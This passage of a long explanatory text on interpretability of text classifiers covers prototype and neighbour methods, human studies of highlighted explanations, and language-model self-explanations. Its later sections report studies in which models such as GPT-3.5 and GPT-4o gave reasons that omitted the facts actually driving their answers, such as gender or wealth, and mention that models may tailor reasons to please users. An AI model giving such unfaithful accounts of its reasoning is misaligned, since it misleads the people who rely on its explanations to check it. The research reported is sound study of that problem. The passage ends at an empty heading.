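A classifier can also use its training texts directly, without prototypes. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, take a trained neural network and record each layer's output for every training example. For a new input, they find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer, then predict the class from the labels of these neighbours.

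With five layers, there are 375 neighbours. If 300 are propaganda, the other 75 have a different label. The method then calculates the share of held-out examples that had at least 75 neighbours whose labels differed from the example's correct label. If that share is 40%, "propaganda" gets a credibility of 0.40. The method predicts the label with the highest credibility. Credibility also helps to spot unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave images of letters to a network trained on digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the ordinary network's average confidence was 33%.

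Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber applied the method to text in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018). On five classification tasks, replacing the network's usual last step with the neighbours' vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But when they looked at the neighbours of film-review sentences and sentence pairs, they found none that a person could interpret.

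They used the neighbours to produce keywords instead. Their method deletes one word at a time and measures the fall in conformity, which is the percentage of neighbours in the predicted class. It highlighted an average of 3.65 words per film-review sentence, compared with 5.79 for a method that measures the fall in the network's confidence. It also handled context better. In 66 favourable reviews, they put "terribly" before a word of praise, as in "terribly impressive". The confidence method gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, where 1 is the most negative word in the review, while the conformity method gave it 7.9.

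The shorter highlights look more sensible, which supports their plausibility more than their faithfulness. Like other deletion methods, this one can miss evidence that a review repeats, in which case it sometimes highlights nothing.

In Papernot and McDaniel's classifier, the neighbours affect the decision, because changing their labels would change the vote. Someone can also retrieve neighbours for an ordinary classifier that decides without them, but changing those neighbours' labels would have no effect unless someone retrained the classifier. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes the neighbour method as post-hoc.

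### Typical texts and the exceptions

Prototypes and neighbours give a poor idea of a whole collection if they leave out its unusual texts. MMD-critic, the method in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), therefore selects both typical examples and "criticisms", which are examples that the typical ones do not represent. It summarises the data and does not need a classifier.

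It uses a similarity k between any two examples. From n examples, it looks for a set S of m prototypes that maximises

J(S) = (2/nm) · Σ k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) − (1/m²) · Σ k(x<sub>j</sub>, x<sub>l</sub>).

The first sum runs over all pairs of an example and a prototype, so it rewards prototypes that resemble many examples. The second runs over all pairs of prototypes, and penalises prototypes that resemble each other. (Unlike ProtoTEx's prototypes, these are real examples from the data.)

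Suppose four of ten propaganda sentences use name-calling, four cast doubt and two compare someone to Hitler. Two sentences have similarity 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. A pair of name-calling sentences scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A name-calling sentence and one that casts doubt score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the highest score of any pair. A name-calling sentence and a Hitler comparison score 0.1.

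To find the criticisms, the method computes for every example

f(x) = average similarity to all examples − average similarity to the prototypes.

This value is 0.2 for the Hitler comparisons and −0.1 for the others, so a Hitler comparison becomes the criticism. The method picks the examples with the largest absolute values, and an extra term favours criticisms that differ from each other. A large negative value means that the prototypes overrepresent examples of that kind.

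MMD-critic picks prototypes one at a time, as SP-LIME picks posts. The guarantee of reaching 63% of the best score applies to MMD-critic only under strict conditions. According to slides by Jitkrittum (2017), *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, one condition is that the similarity between any two different examples is at most k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), where n is the number of examples and k* is an example's similarity to itself. For ten sentences, this limit is k*/1,177, so the guarantee would not cover the example above.

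The slides also reproduce the paper's user test, in which four men assigned photographs of animals to one of six related groups:

| What they saw of each group | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Four people are too few to establish that criticisms help, and Jitkrittum asks about the small number. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, pointed out that people might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms. In a later study with images, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), MMD-critic scored 50.64 with criticisms and 53.18 with prototypes alone, and another method of selecting examples did better than both.

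A criticism is an example that is unusual for its collection, but a classifier may still classify it correctly. Even one of the conference's reviewers confused the two, describing the method as finding examples where a model performs badly.

### Similar in what respect?

A network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images in that class, which showed seven black and three white basketball players. These images shared many features with the photograph, including a ball in the air, the position of the arms and white clothing. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball mattered. When they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players.

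The crop is much better evidence about the ball than the neighbours are, because the neighbours only suggested what to test. They also all came from the predicted class, so they could not show whether images with other labels were just as close. For text, a display could also show the conformity score and the nearest example with a different label.

Another remedy is to highlight the words responsible for the similarity. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, do this in both the new text and the prototype. They first make the prototypes easier to show by moving each one, during training, onto the nearest training text of its class. They also restrict what counts as similar. A sentence's encoding mixes information about topic, style and opinion, so the classifier learns a weight w<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 for each of its numbers and measures

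similarity(u, v) = Σ w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub> / (√(Σ w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>²) · √(Σ w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>²)).

On news stories encoded by BERT, these weights raised accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%.

To choose the highlights, the method repeatedly deletes the word whose removal lowers the similarity most. It assumes that deleting ten words erases the similarity entirely, and highlights the fewest words that account for 75% of the total drop. The highlighted words can differ between the two texts. For example, one review says an "insufferable" film will put the viewer to sleep, and its prototype calls a different film "plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted".

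Deleting the highlighted words from the new reviews lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict design. The two figures come from different classifiers, and the test did not cover the highlights in the prototypes. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder remains a black box. The highlights show which words lead the encoder to treat two texts as similar, but not why.

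Highlights inside training examples can also reveal patterns that a highlight on the new text would miss. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted spurious cues, such as particular first names, in favourable film reviews. Nine graduate students then tried to identify the cues from ten misclassified reviews per method:

| Explanation | Cues identified | Average time |
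|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Students who saw only whole training reviews mostly gave up early. The study is small, but the gap between 3.7% and 47.0% suggests that showing an example without pointing out what matters in it leaves readers too much to work out. The combined method still needs a set of test texts that the classifier gets wrong because of the cue, a requirement that Pezeshkpour and colleagues call its biggest caveat.

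Highlighted words can't express every kind of similarity. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) also shows readers other pairs of texts that a model considers equally similar, so they can infer what the pairs have in common. *Xetrieval* (2026) states directly what a search query and a document have in common. It breaks their encodings into features, each described in ordinary language, and lists the features active in both. This explains a search engine's similarity score, but for a classifier, someone would still have to show that the shared features affected the decision.

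### Prototypes for language models

Recent work applies prototypes to longer texts and larger models. A single prototype is a poor match for a review that praises the view but complains about the staff, so *ProtoSiTex* (2025) uses prototypes to give one text several finer-grained labels.

*Learning to Explain* (2025) uses prototypes to explain a large language model's classifications. It groups the encoded training sentences into clusters, takes the centre of each cluster as a prototype and shows the training sentence nearest to it. It then compares every sentence of a new text with the prototypes and adds up the sentences' predictions. A reader can trace this sum exactly, but a second, simpler model computes it, standing in for the language model as in LIME.

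Other researchers build prototypes into the language model itself. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention mechanism with a module based on prototypes, and reports that some of these come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman". In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), researchers can calculate how much each prototype contributed to the prediction of a word, and can switch the prototype off to see the effect. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a name and description for each prototype, mainly from the words it favours and summaries of the training passages that activate it most. The paper offers these labels only as summaries of surface behaviour. A wrong label leaves the calculated contribution correct but misleads the reader about what the prototype represents.

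## Fake hotel reviews: whether highlights and examples help people judge

The ProtoTEx study found that explanations help people recognise propaganda, provided that the classifier is usually right. Explanations might help more when the classifier is much better than people at the task, because people could learn from it. Detecting fake hotel reviews is such a task. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 reviews invented by crowd workers. Their linear bag-of-words classifier correctly classified about 87% of the reviews it had not trained on, while people without help do no better than chance.

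### Nine kinds of help

Lai and Tan recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and gave each one of nine kinds of help, with 80 workers per kind. Every worker practised on three reviews, then judged 20 new ones and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They saw one of the following:

- the review alone
- the ten words in the review with the largest weights, all highlighted in the same colour
- the same ten words in shades of blue, darker for larger weights
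- the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training set
- the classifier's label
- the label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate
- the label with the similar reviews, with the shaded highlights, or with shaded highlights on random words.

The highlights didn't show whether a word pointed to a genuine review or a fake one, because that would have given away the label.

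| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and statement of accuracy | 74.6% |
| Classifier without a person | 87.0% |

The label alone raised workers' accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Highlights without the label helped only slightly. Shaded highlights were the best of the explanations, but workers who saw them were still significantly less accurate than those who saw the label. Similar reviews without the label made no significant difference to accuracy and took the most time, an average of 14.4 minutes for the task, compared with 8.3 minutes for workers who saw the label and the statement of accuracy.

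Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain from highlights came from the practice reviews. One of these was fake and had "my" highlighted many times. A worker reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews and treating those with the most uses of "my" and "I" as fake.

### Following the label, right or wrong

Adding highlights to the label raised workers' accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%. The highlights may have helped workers judge the reviews, but workers could also have improved simply by following the label more often, since the classifier was far more accurate than they were.

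Workers with the label and shaded highlights followed the label 78.7% of the time. A worker is right either by following a correct label or by rejecting a wrong one, so it is possible to work out how often they did each. Let a be the share of correct labels that they followed, and b the share of wrong labels that they followed. Then

0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787 (how often they followed the label)

0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725 (how often they were right).

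This gives about 0.79 for a and 0.74 for b, meaning that workers followed about 79% of the correct labels but also 74% of the wrong ones. Someone who followed the label 78.7% of the time without reading any reviews would have been right 71.2% of the time, only 1.3 percentage points less than these workers.

Workers also followed the label significantly more often when it came with random highlights than when it appeared alone. They followed it 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. The real highlights therefore had some effect, but part of the increase came simply from showing an explanation.

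Statements of accuracy had a similar effect. In another experiment, Lai and Tan falsely told workers that the classifier was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even workers who read "50%" followed its label more often than workers who read no figure, although a classifier with that accuracy is no better than guessing. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

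### Training people first

People may need to learn what the highlights mean before they can use them. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this in three experiments with 480 workers each, again on hotel reviews. Workers first went through a tutorial with guidelines from scientific papers (for example, fake reviews use more superlatives and say less about the room's layout), ten training reviews with highlights and labels, or both.

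In the first experiment, workers then judged 20 reviews without help. They were right about 60% of the time after a tutorial, while the classifier's accuracy was 86.3%. Only the guidelines and ten randomly chosen reviews did significantly better than no tutorial. Reviews picked by SP-LIME did no better than random ones, although SP-LIME's picks had clearly helped workers compare the newsgroup classifiers. Workers liked the tutorials more than the results justified. 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples called the tutorial useful.

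In the second experiment, everyone took the same tutorial, and most workers also had help while judging. Highlights in a single colour did not make workers significantly more accurate than having no help. Highlights that marked evidence of a genuine review in green and evidence of a fake one in red raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's label, a statement of the classifier's accuracy or the guidelines did not significantly raise accuracy further.

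Coloured highlights reveal much of the classifier's label, although Lai and colleagues see them as a way to help people while still letting them decide. In their illustration, a fake review has seven red words and three green ones, so a reader can guess the classifier's answer by counting. This would explain why showing the label as well added so little.

With coloured highlights, 26 of 320 workers (8.1%) got more of their 20 reviews right than the classifier did, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Some of them may have been lucky, since each judged only 20 reviews.

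The third experiment compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from BERT, which was more accurate (90.9%). People did best with the linear classifier's highlights, next best with LIME's highlights for BERT, and worst with highlights based on BERT's attention weights. Attention weights have no sign, so those highlights could not use two colours, which may partly explain why people did worst with them. Tutorials helped people with all three kinds of highlights.

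Interviews with 16 students suggest why the tutorials helped so little. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as evidence, and 7 of them relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Lai and colleagues think "Chicago" suggests a fake because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of specific places in it. Readers who see only a highlight on "Chicago" don't learn this reason, so they can't tell when the pattern will fail, for example in a review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago as a comparison.

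### Catching the classifier's mistakes

A person who checks a classifier's decisions is useful only if they reject some of the wrong ones. Highlights could help, since they sometimes reveal a bad reason for a decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP to examine a classifier of toxic comments. When the classifier wrongly labeled a comment toxic, the highlights sometimes fell on a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term, that was harmless in context. One mislabeled comment was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". The analysis did not test whether readers would notice the problem.

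In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to predict whether most others would consider a social media post toxic, with advice from an unreliable classifier. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people were right or how often they agreed with the classifier, but they made the task less demanding and changed the kinds of errors people made. A company with many posts to review may still find explanations useful for reducing effort, though they don't improve error detection.

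Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in each earlier study reporting benefits, the classifier alone was more accurate than the person and classifier together. In Lai and Tan's study, for example, people helped by the classifier were right at most 74.6% of the time, so leaving the decision to the classifier would have been better. The team, which included LIME's inventor Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good and might correct each other's mistakes.

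They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with about 100 in each condition after screening. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive. One task used beer reviews and the other used book reviews, and the AI was right about 84% of the time on each. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the AI scored 65%. Participants earned more for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, so they could not get the extra money by always following the AI.

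Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words from LIME or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument. Here is how accurate people were on the beer reviews:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
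| Person with answer, confidence and LIME highlights for that answer | 88% |

People and the AI did better together than either alone, but the highlights did not improve their performance further. The other two tasks gave the same result. Explanations made by the researchers did no better than LIME's on the reviews, so poor highlights were probably not the main problem.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would offset a loss of about five points on the other eight. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when people become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

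Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone would not have made most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants learned the correct answer after every review, which an analyst in a real job seldom does.

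Explaining only the predicted class may also stop people from reading further. The AI wrongly labelled one book review "positive" when it had a favourable sentence near the start but a negative ending. A reader who saw only the favourable sentence highlighted could easily stop there. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. People then relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also benefited less from its correct answers.

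They then combined the two approaches, highlighting both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A confidence score is hard to improve on for these reviews because seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set were in the less confident half.

Bansal and colleagues coded participants' descriptions of their own methods. Of the 138 participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and another 29 said they used them to read faster.

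### Judging a classifier and judging a case

In the newsgroup experiments, crowd workers used LIME's highlights to pick the better of two classifiers. The people in the hotel and beer experiments instead had to judge one text at a time, so their results don't necessarily contradict the newsgroup results.

Someone comparing classifiers can combine evidence from several texts, and noticing once that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism may be enough to choose between them. Noticing this doesn't help much in judging whether a particular post is about atheism, because a classifier can reach a correct answer for a bad reason. The classifier that relied on headers classified 94% of the newsgroup posts correctly, so a person who reversed its decision every time the highlights looked silly would have made many more mistakes than they corrected.

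Readers also need to know what good evidence looks like. Lai and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a model imitates human judgement and tasks where it may discover patterns that people don't know. People can already tell a post about Christianity from one about atheism, so they can recognise a strange reason as a fault. They can't do this with fake reviews. "Chicago" is useful evidence in reviews of Chicago hotels, but it looks as irrelevant as "Posting" to someone who doesn't know why it matters.

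Highlights are therefore better suited to a developer looking for faults in a classifier than to a moderator deciding on one post. Judging the book reviews involved some of both tasks, because participants seem to have learned from repeated mistakes how far to trust the AI and then used this when judging further reviews.

### Predicting the classifier and changing its mind

If highlights teach people how a classifier works, those people should be able to predict what it will do with a new text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 people and the same kind of hotel reviews. Participants first guessed whether the classifier had called a review genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its decision, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could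 see the classifier's new output as they typed.

Each person practised on 20 reviews and was tested on 10, with one test review after every two practice reviews. Only the practice reviews came with explanations, which people saw after guessing. Each person tried about 225 versions of the reviews in total.

For BERT, some people saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral starting point to the text. Others saw highlights from a linear classifier the researchers trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT's answer on 88.2% of them. One group also saw a list of the linear classifier's 20 strongest words for each class.

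| Classifier | Explanation during practice | Classifier's label guessed correctly | Decisions reversed on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Imitator's weights and strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

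No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. Even the linear classifier's own weights, which are about as faithful as a keyword explanation can be, made no significant difference. Knowing some of the weights is not enough to predict the total. In the toy spam filter, someone who knows that "click" and "free" count towards spam still can't tell whether a new message reaches the threshold.

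Editing requires less knowledge, because people only have to find a few words that push the score in the right direction. People who had seen the list of the imitator's strongest words reversed 31.6% of BERT's decisions, compared with 12.4% for those who had no explanation. LIME's highlights did not help on the test reviews, although people paid attention to them. In the LIME group, 67% of first word replacements were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of words.

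This is probably because LIME explains one review at a time, and its words may not carry over to the next, while the list applies to any review and people can remember words from it. The imitator was useful even though it disagreed with BERT on more than a tenth of the reviews, so a less exact explanation can be more practical than one fitted to a single text. The list is just as useful to someone who writes fake reviews and wants to avoid detection.

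### How much to highlight, and how readers see it

Training often favours short rationales, as in the beer-review model of Lei and colleagues. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) tested whether short rationales help people, by having them judge the sentiment of documents from rationales of different lengths. Rationales that were too short helped them no more than randomly masked text. People need more context than a few words provide, although a few words may be enough for a network trained on such fragments.

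Even a faithful highlight of a suitable length can mislead if readers misjudge the strength of the colour. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed crowd workers highlighted texts in English and German and asked how important the words were to the model. They used a statistical model to identify which features of the text and the display affected the answers. The importance people perceived differed systematically from the importance the highlights were meant to convey. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) examines how the words next to a given word affect its perceived importance.

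Some of this distortion is probably visual. A long word has more coloured area than a short one with the same weight, so it could easily look more important. Readers may also assume the classifier reasons as they would, and give extra importance to words they consider relevant.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they estimated how much people overrate or underrate each word and adjusted the colours to compensate. In the other, they replaced the colours with bar charts. Both reduced the effect of some of the distorting factors. The adjusted colours no longer match the classifier's numbers, but they may give readers a more accurate idea of those numbers.

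### Explanations in sentences

Readers who see "Chicago" highlighted have to work out why the word matters, but a written explanation can include the reason. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested written explanations with over 450 people who moderated social media posts. Each explanation described the prejudice a post implied. Some participants saw explanations written by experts, and others saw ones written by GPT-3.5, a language model that is now old. The comparison groups saw either no explanation or only the name of the group the post targeted.

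Explanations helped most with posts whose toxicity was subtle. On hard toxic posts, expert explanations improved people's performance by 7.2%, and GPT-3.5's explanations improved it by 2.4%. This is a better result than Carton and colleagues found with highlights on a similar task. One likely reason is that a written explanation can spell out something the reader may have missed, such as a stereotype they don't recognise, which a highlight on an ordinary word can't do. The reader can then check the explanation against the post.

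But these sentences explain the post rather than a classifier's decision. The experts wrote theirs without considering how any classifier had reached its answer. Such an explanation can help a moderator even if the classifier flagged the post for a different reason.

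## Language models that classify text and state their own reasons

If a moderator's classifier is a language model, the moderator can ask it why it flagged a post. This comes close to the AI that Guestrin described to Knight in 2017, one that can hold a conversation and explain itself. The reason a language model gives for its own answer is called a self-explanation.

To use a language model as a classifier, a person only has to write a prompt, which is a set of instructions that goes in along with the text. Suppose the prompt asks whether a review is positive, and the review reads "A gorgeous film, though far too long". The model could explain the label "positive" in several ways:

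- a list of keywords, here just "gorgeous"
- a score for every word, such as 0.8 for "gorgeous" and −0.4 for "long"
- a copy of the review with the decisive words blacked out
- a rewritten review that should get the opposite label, such as "A dreary film, and far too long"
- reasons in free text, such as "The praise for the film's look outweighs the complaint about its length".

A program can check the first four by altering the text and running the model again. Free text is harder to check because it may refer to anything in the review.

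A model's explanation can influence its label only if the model writes the explanation first. The explanation is then part of the text from which the model generates the label.

### Word scores from ChatGPT

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tested the ChatGPT of that time on 100 sentences from film reviews. They asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score between −1 and 1 for every word. They compared these scores with LIME's and with those from simple word deletion, which scores a word by how much the confidence changes without it. When ChatGPT gave the label first, the results were:

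| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Labels reversed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's and took almost no extra computation. LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence, even after Huang and colleagues cut the number of altered copies from 5,000 to an average of 183.

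However, the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Either a sentence has several equally good explanations or, as Huang and colleagues suspect, the tests could not separate good explanations from bad ones. They did not include a comparison with randomly chosen words, which would have helped to settle this.

Short keyword lists, which are closer to what ChatGPT's users normally see, had mixed results. When ChatGPT gave the label first and then listed only the most important fifth of the words, removing those words lowered its confidence by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.18 for the same number of words chosen by LIME. Keeping only ChatGPT's words lowered its confidence by 0.25, slightly less than the 0.26 drop from keeping only LIME's. Removing either set reversed the label 31% of the time.

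Asking for an explanation also seemed to make ChatGPT a worse classifier. It classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it added word scores afterwards and 85% when it wrote the scores first. With keyword lists, the corresponding figures were 83% and 80%. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 sentences, but accuracy fell in all four cases. An explanation written after the label can't affect it, but the request for one could, because it is in the prompt from the start.

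The scores looked like numbers a person would make up. The sentences averaged 18.2 words but had only 2.7 different scores when ChatGPT wrote the scores first, and 5.7 when it wrote them last. Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by putting examples in the prompt. One example gave "great" a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave the word the same score in a different sentence. It had evidently copied the number, since a word's real effect is unlikely to match to three decimals in two sentences.

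### Why deleting a word often changes nothing

An ordinary classifier computes a probability, and deleting a word usually changes it at least slightly. ChatGPT instead wrote its confidence as text, usually as a round number such as 0.8 or 0.9. Deleting a word did not change this number for 54.5% of words when ChatGPT gave the label before the explanation, and for 82.6% when it gave the explanation first.

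The language model classified the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" with a confidence of 0.90. Removing "ever" did not change the confidence, and removing "greatest" as well lowered it to 0.80. It was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. LIME fits its linear model to such confidences, so it has little variation from which to estimate each word's importance.

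Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT inferred the missing words or treated the gaps as typing errors, as a person might. A word with a score of zero may therefore still have played a part in the decision. Someone who runs a language model on their own computers can avoid the rounding by reading the probability it assigns to the word "positive", but the model may still fill in the missing words.

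ChatGPT also sometimes declined to classify meaningless fragments, which an ordinary classifier has to put in some class. Huang and colleagues had to tell ChatGPT to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense.

The prompt is also part of the classifier. A language model may label the same review differently if its instructions change, so LIME must submit every altered copy with the original prompt. If that prompt asks for an explanation, the model writes one for each copy, although nobody will read it.

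### Giving the altered text back to the model

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, made use of this reluctance to classify incomplete texts. Their check for keyword lists works as follows:

1. The model classifies a review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. In a new session, the model lists the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program replaces these words with "REDACTED".
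3. In another new session, the model classifies the altered review with the same prompt as before. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

The check is similar when the model blacks out the words itself. A rewritten review passes if it gets the label the researchers asked for. The new session is necessary because a model that was just asked for a negative review may answer "negative" for that reason alone.

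They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now obsolete, on film reviews and three other reading tasks. No form of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, rewriting worked best for Llama 2, keyword lists for Mistral and blacking out words for the larger Falcon. The larger Llama 2's keyword lists were consistently faithful on only two tasks, neither of them film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to that model's results, so the choice of wording probably didn't cause its mixed results.

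An explanation can pass this check without revealing much. In one example, Llama 2 had to make a scathing film review positive with as few edits as possible. It replaced most of the review with praise for a "must-see" film and classified the result as positive. This shows that Llama 2 recognises praise, but it doesn't show which words made the original review negative. A model could also pass by blacking out the entire review, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

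The evidence on model size has the same weakness. In the tests by Kalyvas and colleagues, larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own label changed, and more of their edits fell within the passages that people had marked as evidence (the correlation with size was 0.78). But larger models also write better, and a rewrite that would change anyone's verdict will usually change the model's own, so the model needs no special knowledge of itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model would pass their check if it imitated people well enough in both classifying and rewriting.

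### Another output of the same model

A language model generates text piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the text so far. One calculation produces the label "positive". Later calculations produce the explanation, and their input includes the prompt, the review and the label.

These later calculations can draw on intermediate results from the earlier ones, so a faithful explanation is possible, but nothing forces the model to use them this way. Its training favours text that people would plausibly write, and people usually justify "positive" by pointing to words of praise. If the model had relied on a famous director's name, it might still list "gorgeous" as its reason. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, like a highlight on "prize" in the toy spam filter.

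The 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that faithful explanations require separating the decision from the writing of the explanation, which a language model doesn't do. It also warns that a model may adapt its reasons to please the user.

Asking a language model for its reasons before the label does not ensure that the label depends only on those reasons. The model still has the whole review as input when it generates the label, and can use any part of it. By contrast, the predictor in the beer-review model of Lei and colleagues received only the selected words.

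### Changing one fact and checking the reasons

To test free-text reasons, researchers can change one fact in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanations mention that fact. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 who was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

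Matton and colleagues measure how much a fact affects the answers by comparing the probabilities of the answers before and after the change:

effect = Σ p<sub>new</sub>(answer) · ln(p<sub>new</sub>(answer) / p<sub>old</sub>(answer)).

For the nurse question, the effect of the swap is 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. It would be 0 if the swap made no difference. If a fact could change in several ways, its effect is the average over those changes. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the facts in a question, between a fact's effect and how often the explanations give it as a reason. The score is high if the explanations mostly cite the facts that matter.

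Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man who help with a bake sale, and asks which of them is "generally incompetent". These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Fact in the question | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the question had no clear answer, because the men's behavior was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently stopped it from choosing, probably because its developers had trained it to avoid stereotypes. The correlation between the two columns is −0.50, but the published score is −0.34 because the researchers' statistical model also takes the other questions into account.

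On 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that it is the most faithful. On the bias questions, for example, the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

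The scores also don't distinguish between the kinds of influence the explanations left out. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of safety training. An employer would probably worry more about the unmentioned social bias, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher. GPT-4o also made the changes to the questions and judged what the explanations cited, so its errors may have affected all the results.

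### Hints that the written reasoning omits

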